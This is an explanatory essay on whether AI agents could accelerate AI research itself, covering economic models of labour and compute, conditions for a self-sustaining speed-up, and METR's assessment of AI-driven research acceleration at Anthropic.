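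Weak links could also delay a speed-up without preventing it. Charles Jones expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their account, automation helps mainly by shifting more of the work to machines, which improve faster. For AI research, this would mean modest gains while people still do a few essential tasks, followed by much larger ones if agents take over those tasks too.

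### Measuring the elasticity directly

Past spending can't show how far research labour can replace compute, because chips, staff and training runs all grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead. In one, organisers would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. Random assignment matters because good researchers tend to get more chips, which makes compute look more useful than it is. Whitfill and Wu also say they plan randomised trials.

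Agents make it possible to vary labour as well, and by much larger factors than any employer could. A trial could give the same problem and the same chips to one agent, ten agents and 1,000 agents. With equal weights, 1,000 times the labour would produce about twice the progress if r is −1, and about 32 times if r is close to 0. With only ten times the labour, progress would increase by a factor of about 1.8 or 3.2, and these results would be difficult to tell apart when two runs of the same agent can differ a great deal.

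The organiser would also have to vary the compute. Copies of one model often have the same ideas, so 1,000 agents may supply far less than 1,000 times the useful labour. If they achieved little, the organiser could give some of the groups ten times as many chips. A large improvement would suggest that compute had been the limit, while a small one would suggest a shortage of good ideas. The result would apply only to agents with that model's abilities, since a better model might learn more from each test.

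Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in larger ones. Researchers could develop improvements at one size, without access to anything bigger, and then measure how much of each gain remains at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute. If most of it remained, companies could rely on small tests, and Whitfill and Wu's baseline model would be closer to the truth. The frontier-experiment model would be more accurate if the gains shrank or their ranking changed.

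A third proposal is to measure how much of software progress comes from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did this with very small models. Repeating that experiment near the frontier would cost far more, and so would the last steps of the scaling study. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations could afford the training runs.

The companies that can afford such experiments also have records that would help without them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring standard reports on AI research, and say that better estimates need data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Several years of these figures would replace the fixed ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

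## Whether a speed-up would feed on itself

If agents can replace some of the compute in AI research, a company will move faster, but its pace might rise once and then stay level. For the pace to keep rising on the same chips, the resulting better models would have to speed up research again, by enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

### How the loop works

If agents discover a more efficient training algorithm, the company can use it to train a better model on the same chips, and that model finds the next improvement sooner. But the easy discoveries run out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a company can do only once.

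Eth and Davidson use an example to show how either force can outweigh the other. In it, a company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double the number of copies the chips can run, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that requires 18, the four copies need four and a half months, and progress fizzles out because each doubling takes longer than the last.

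Now suppose each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and 1.1 months, and if nothing intervened, the number of copies would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the one before.

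### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues write the same contest as a formula. It uses elasticities, which here means the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates by itself if:

direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The direct effect is how much a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency changes the amount of new efficiency researchers find each year without help from AI. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, or leave only the harder ones to find. The part in brackets is the loop through AI, in which greater efficiency makes the model more capable and a more capable model speeds up discovery.

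The total has to exceed one because growth is relative to the current level. If efficiency is 100 and researchers add 50 in a year, it grows by 50%. Once it reaches 200, they have to add more than 100 a year for it to grow faster than 50%.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises discovery by 0.5%. The loop adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Growth slows down because the total is below 1. If better agents increase the effect of capability on discovery from 0.5 to 0.75, the total rises to 1.1 and growth speeds up.

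In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below one, and steady growth has required more and more research. Studies of past progress in software and AI also find a direct effect below one without AI's help. A self-sustaining acceleration would therefore depend on the loop through AI.

### Two paths that start alike

Suppose a company's software normally doubles four times a year, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of its AI. Agents then raise the pace to eight doublings a year. The pace could stay there, or it could keep rising, with each doubling taking 3.4% less time than the one before.

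| Doublings of software | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Each gain speeds up the next | 9.2 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 49.1 |

In the first year, the two paths differ by only 15%, and estimates of software progress are far too uncertain to detect that. By the third year, the accelerating company is progressing more than three times as fast as the other.

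Measuring more often would help a little. The accelerating company makes 4.2 doublings in the first six months and 5.0 in the next six, while the other makes four in each. But one unusually good model or a delivery of new chips could cause a difference of that size.

### How strong the loop is now

To put numbers on their condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experiment compute and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes:

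return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One estimate of this return is 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The efficiency figure is based on the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and the effort figure is based on the growth of staff and experiment compute, which have both roughly tripled each year.

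They measure capability with the ECI, on which a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, and assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds just as much. Gaining one ECI point therefore takes roughly 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, finding the next 15% at the same pace takes 15% more research effort. A model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%, or the following point will take longer to reach. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

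To estimate the actual gain, they start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. To average 15% per point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

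Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people were judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2 to 4% per point. Engineers' labour is also only part of research effort. If labour makes up a third of it and experiment compute the rest, making labour four times as productive multiplies the total by about 1.6, or 3% per point.

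However, Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose engineers were 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. The gain would have been 3% per point in the first half and 15% in the second. The average would still be 9%, but the newest models would already be at the threshold.

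The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency grows. The table below applies the same calculation to other estimates, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5×, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small training runs | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5×, their estimate for frontier runs | 0.8 | 18% |
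| 3×, the calibration | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10×, the best guess in Epoch AI's review | 2.1 | 7% |

At tenfold growth, even a 9% gain would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, the return is lower than in the table and the threshold is higher. The calibration gives some reason to think the loop has been too weak on average since early 2025, but it doesn't show whether that is still true.

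### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the research and the number of chips stayed fixed. They estimate the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles each time the total research to date doubles. If the returns are above one, progress accelerates.

Their best data comes from image recognition, where returns were about 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Allowing for better models and later training, they put the returns for AI at about 1 to 4, then lower this to about 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips would no longer be growing.

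Even returns below one could bring a burst of progress. If the first doubling took a month and returns were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) continues this work with simulations. Its median estimate of returns is 1.2, which it reaches by adjusting the image-recognition figure five times:

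| Adjustment | Returns |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better models are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Later training and tools add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms that need larger computers | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas run out before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Each adjustment involves guesswork, and small changes matter because the result is close to one. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought chose 2. Choosing 1.7 would have given a result of about 1.0, the border between acceleration and slowdown. Forethought's simulations use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the result.

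The simulations calculate the length of each doubling from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/returns − 1))

Here p is the number of doublings in the pace of progress from each doubling of the researchers working in parallel. Its median value is 0.3, so doubling the workforce makes progress only 23% faster, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. With returns of 1.2, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the last, as in the accelerating series above.

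Forethought also assumes in its simulations that full automation at first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It puts the limit of what software can achieve on fixed chips 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away, with returns falling steadily towards zero as software approaches that limit. If returns start at 1.2, they drop below one a sixth of the way there, so even in the median case the acceleration is temporary.

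In about 60% of the simulations, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes at least ten. A year's worth of progress is what software and compute together produce in a year at the recent rate, and Forethought attributes half of that to each. If software progress became eight times faster and never sped up further, it would therefore produce four years' worth of progress in one. The 60% figure depends heavily on the size of this initial speed-up and isn't an estimate of how likely the loop is to sustain itself. Ten years' worth in one would require software progress to be 20 times faster on average, which is much harder to reach without further acceleration.

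Cunningham and colleagues and Forethought give similar estimates of the returns to research (1 and 1.2), but they make different assumptions about how much of the work AI does. In Forethought's simulations AI does all of it, so doubling software also doubles the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model to people who use AI as an assistant, whose output rises much less with each new model. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain a speed-up today but become strong enough after full automation.

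Whether full automation comes soon is a separate question. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with outstanding forecasting records, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI's contribution to research as having two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

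Suppose AI could do half of all research tasks at no cost. People would still have to do the other half, and with the model's central settings, research capacity could rise only about sixfold. Suppose instead that AI learned to do nearly every task but never became cheaper to run. If the company employed 1,000 researchers and its chips could do the work of another 1,000, its capacity could never exceed that of 2,000 researchers.

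Efficiency and capability have separate returns, and both have to exceed one for a speed-up to feed on itself. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The estimate for capability, 3.45, comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete and an assumption about how research work divides into short and long tasks. Under that assumption, AI takes on 60% of the remaining human work each time that length doubles. If people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them with 20% and the next with 8%.

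The author then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of cases. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. How fast efficiency grows matters most. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The estimates he used for this growth run from 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

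His efficiency returns are close to Forethought's 1.2, but the two models treat capability differently. Forethought counts a more capable AI as equivalent to extra copies, which doubles its estimate of returns. In the two-part model, taking over new tasks can't make up for a lack of cheap AI labour, which makes an explosion harder to reach. But the model leaves out experiment compute and training compute, so a shortage of either could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It also always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over every task.

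### How far short the loop might fall

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress and thinks AI will eventually improve itself without human help, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's estimate implies a much wider gap than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two to feed on itself. The two differ mainly over how much today's models add to research. If labour makes up a third of research effort, the loop is about 5 times too weak with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, and about 11 times too weak with the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey. So a gap as large as Naam's is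 plausible if engineers overstate their gains or if most research effort is compute.

Naam also points out that real research is much harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, models achieved an 80% success rate without help only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes or less. Results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026.

This matters for the two-part model's capability condition, which depends on how fast task length grows. With the model's central settings, the condition holds if task length doubles in about 15 months or less. If it doubled every 15 months, July's figure would have been only about 15% above the seven-month average, which would be easy to miss. At the faster rate the author took from METR, it would have been about 60% above the average. OpenAI's data therefore casts doubt on the estimate of 3.45 but doesn't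 show that the condition fails. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects the loop to weaken as it runs. In his view, runaway progress requires that models can keep improving themselves, each generation brings larger gains than the last, and no friction builds up. He thinks AI will become central to building new models, but that friction will break all three assumptions.

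One obstacle to a self-reinforcing speed-up is that agents work best on a single score, such as test loss, while a good model has to do many things well at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in later training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also expects adding agents to produce more and more repetition. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun offers some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements.

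Forethought's simulations already allow for repeated work, since doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 23%. Progress can still accelerate despite some waste, as long as returns stay above one. In the simulations, returns fall gradually towards a distant limit. Lambert expects them to fall faster because he thinks each advance makes AI systems more complex and the next advance harder. Neither side has measured how quickly returns fall for frontier models. Lambert relies on experience of training models, and Forethought calls its own estimate of the limit a massive uncertainty.

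He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", but whether it does depends on the scale used to measure it. Every tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points on the ECI, so if scores rose by a steady 15 points a year without extra compute, efficiency would be growing exponentially. A linear rise on the ECI would therefore rule out an acceleration but not rapid progress.

### How shortages could stop an acceleration

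The condition can hold at first and fail later, because each gain changes the balance between inputs. Suppose labour and experiment compute start with equal weight and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed then raises research output by a third, but going from 10 to 20 times the original labour raises output by only 5%.

If returns started at 1.2, they would fall below one after labour had grown by 40%. With an elasticity of 0.83, labour could grow about fivefold before that happened. Forethought's simulations can't show this kind of stall because they use an elasticity of 1, at which every doubling of labour raises output by the same percentage. Better algorithms could delay the stall by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

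A shortage of training compute could have a similar effect if new algorithms, like many past ones, improve results only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix, where capability would eventually stop improving. But past researchers may have found so many such algorithms because they expected runs to keep growing. Agents with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work in runs those chips can support.

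Training also takes time. If each new model needs a three-month run, agents that find improvements every week still have to wait for the model that would make them better researchers. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. When Forethought included this trade-off in its simulations, the results hardly changed. That test assumes developers can keep shortening runs, which may be difficult if a model has to learn from long tasks.

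Better models could also bring in extra revenue that relieves a compute shortage, a second loop that Cunningham and colleagues include in a broader version of their model. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loop 0.5, together they would exceed the threshold of one. But a company can adopt a new algorithm much faster than it can build a data centre. Local opposition can delay construction further, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

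A shortage of data could stop the acceleration in some fields but not in others. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research, such as coding and designing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in easily checked work is more likely in the near term than one across all fields.

The feedback loop would weaken if agents lacked the data that Tom Reed thinks they need to learn how to choose between research projects. If agents became much faster at everything except that choice, the company's research would speed up but then stop accelerating, at least until the company collected enough examples or found a way for agents to learn from fewer.

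## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies hold most of the records that could show how much AI speeds up their research, and outsiders rarely see them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of such records. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up, so the result is a serious test of the view that compute sets the pace of AI progress.

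### Eleven weeks of access

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it could see (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

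In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed with one another. Most of those who worked on the project settled on a figure of about two.

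Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

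Anthropic was preparing to go public, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to make rapid progress. METR's interests are less obvious. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models.

### Two years of benchmark progress in one

Anthropic combines benchmark results into its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were outside that interval, closer to 1.3 or 3.

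Three unreleased models make a large difference to the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they finished training between July and October 2026. They continue the steeper line, which doesn't fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could see just that one jump.

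Anthropic's recent estimates were lower. About six weeks before thezvi's article, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the company's report on the model's abilities and risks) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's confidence interval covers all three numbers, so they aren't clear evidence that the pace is rising.

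METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and fewer models. Lorica reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, almost every version gave a result near two.

The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. Catching up would make the result much weaker, since a company that is behind can copy what has already worked elsewhere. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's finding using public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but 80,000 Hours reports that he ended up convinced.

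The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by different reasoning. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, and one unusually large run adds another 6. The index rises by 20 points that year, about 1.4 times the old rate, but the next year's gain is 14 again. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores aren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish. He may be right, but outsiders can't check the unpublished evidence.

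### The public trend

The whole field had a similar speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April of that year, and that the length of tasks in METR's measurements began growing 40% faster in October. In a separate analysis of four measures, it found that three fit best with one trend for reasoning models and another for all other models. On those three, reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

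Several things changed in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so Epoch AI can't separate their effects. But AI agents could do little research in 2024, so the pace has already nearly doubled once without much help from AI, probably because companies found a new way to train models.

The public frontier doesn't yet show a second doubling. On Epoch AI's index, the best model went from 150 points in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. The index excludes the unreleased models that make Anthropic's own trend so steep. If those models are as good as METR's figures imply, the public trend should steepen once Anthropic or its rivals release models of that quality.

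### Why bigger training runs don't explain it

METR began with expectations close to the compute-limited view. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, includes METR's reasoning that a clear acceleration would be surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. METR reasoned that a faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

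METR could see how much training compute Anthropic had used in each area of its work, and it is confident that faster growth in that compute didn't cause the acceleration. As a rough calculation, if ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to AECI, as it does to the public index, raising AECI's growth from 14 to 27 points a year would take an extra sevenfold increase in training compute every year, on top of the usual growth. A company whose training compute had been growing fivefold a year would have had to increase it about 35-fold a year instead. METR would almost certainly have noticed such a large increase in the company's records.

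This finding covers only the compute used for training. Anthropic may have used much more compute for experiments, or for running agents, while its training runs grew at the old rate. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of it came from AI.

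Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it grew at an annualized rate of eightfold. Income growing this fast lets a company hire faster, buy more data and test more ideas, even if its largest training runs don't grow any faster.

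### Where the 80% comes from

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. According to 80,000 Hours, METR considered three alternative explanations, which were a hiring spree, a large collection of new data and a major research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted.

Progress sped up around October 2025, roughly when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with Claude having contributed to the speedup. One researcher told METR that people now find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

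But METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens the argument from timing. If something else caused much of the initial speed-up, Claude's new coding ability may have arrived at the same time by coincidence. METR's estimate then depends on AI having become the main cause later, as the others faded. This is possible, because the models improved a great deal during the year, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

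On the simplest reading, other causes alone would have made progress 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that to 2 times, an increase of about two thirds.

Anthropic's staff told METR that this help comes mainly from AI assisting people who still run the research, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. The doubling is therefore weak evidence of what cheap autonomous experiments would do. If the doubling is real, most of it came before such experiments were common, and any gain from them would be added to it.

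Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. Extending a six-month trend that far is risky, because the quarter of the work that Claude already leads was probably the easiest to hand over.

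The share is also a poor guide to how much AI has sped up research. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. A much larger speedup would require AI to also speed up the work that people still lead.

### What staff say and what trials find

Anthropic's staff believe the gains are far larger. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company working faster.

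Even if the 12 were accurate, it would raise total research effort by a factor of only about 2.3, again assuming that labour makes up a third of that effort. With software supplying 46% of progress, the overall pace would rise by a factor of 1.6. A doubling of progress is therefore compatible with either an enormous or a modest gain in personal productivity.

Before it went to Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

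The main reason for caution is a METR trial in which developers worked 19% more slowly with AI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists press coverage of the trial. In a trial of this kind, researchers decide at random when people may use AI, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed. The LessWrong user wunan cites the trial in a discussion of a system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. wunan argues that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true gain was probably smaller.

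The trial tested much weaker tools than those of late 2026, so the 19% slowdown is surely out of date. But people may still misjudge their own speed, and no later trial has tested the models METR studied at Anthropic.

Code output is easier to count than productivity but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output for the second quarter of 2026, and METR (2026) published a note in July on what this implies for research. The note's assumptions and conclusion are the opinion of one researcher, Thomas Kwa, and others at METR disagree with him.

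His approach treats code and all other research work as two inputs that can partly replace each other. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both, instant coding would free only the half she spends on code. She could then run twice as many experiments, which would require twice as much code, not eight times as much.

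An eightfold rise is possible only if extra code is useful even without an equal increase in the other work. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and the other work is 0.5, coding must have become about 23 times faster, compared with eight times faster if the elasticity is 1. Her research output rises by nearly the same amount in both cases, 2.7 times in the first and 2.8 times in the second.

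A gain of almost three times per researcher is well below the 12 times in the Slack polls. It would be lower still if AI writes longer programs for the same job, or if people now keep code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks could also exaggerate how much better models have become at research. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks, which Naam used in September, are one check on this. OpenAI extended them in November, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon.

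Naam calculates from these figures that models at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The equivalent at Google is about nine minutes. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

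Part of the gap arises because the measures use different people's time. METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too long.

Agents that can only do short tasks could still speed up progress a lot. A researcher who gives an agent thirty 15-minute jobs a day, and can quickly spot the six that fail, may get through far more work than before. The growth rate of task length is a better test of the effect than the current length. Naam notes that each gain of about five points on the public index has coincided with a doubling of the task length at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the length would double about every four months, and at 27 points about every two.

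From June to October, OpenAI's real figure grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. This is good evidence that gains on clean tasks carry over only partly to research. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose tasks and models differ from OpenAI's. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data of the same quality. With such data, readers could see whether Anthropic's real tasks had also sped up since October 2025.

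Benchmarks, and indexes built from them, can also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold in its safety policy at almost exactly the speed METR found. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is two years of ordinary progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to produce an even greater speed-up if it continues. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would have a smaller effect.

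In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

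METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they hadn't. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

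On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

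Waiting for firm evidence means acting late, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration in time. But outsiders can't judge a decision that rests on unpublished forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't say which models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them. McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks, and it had not been published as of 12 November.

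### How tight the compute limit can be

METR's result can help test an economist's formula that caps the gain from extra research labour. Suppose again that software supplies 46% of progress. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made software improve about 2.7 times as fast. With equal weights for labour and compute, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap the gain at 2 times, however much labour AI added. METR's central estimate therefore counts against a cap that low, but it is consistent with an elasticity of 0.71, which allows a gain of up to 5.7 times.

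If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right, AI made software improve only about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with even the tightest limit. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, and that AI didn't help the company learn more from each experiment. If experiment compute grew faster than that, AI would account for less of the gain.

Compute still matters a great deal even if METR is right. Anthropic's training compute kept growing throughout the period. Assuming the same 46% share, halting that growth would cut the pace from twice the old rate to about 1.5 times that rate.

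The result is much less informative about domain data, because AECI consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on those tasks while gaining little in medicine or law.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months from algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. The analysis also covers only a year, and companies have already ordered most of the chips and buildings they will use in that time, so it wouldn't detect a shortage of money in 2028.

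### A boost or a drastic change

Five years at double the pace would bring ten years of progress. That would be a very large boost, but the 2024 speed-up was about the same size and didn't lead to runaway progress. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion mean ten years of progress in a single year, and METR's range is well below that.

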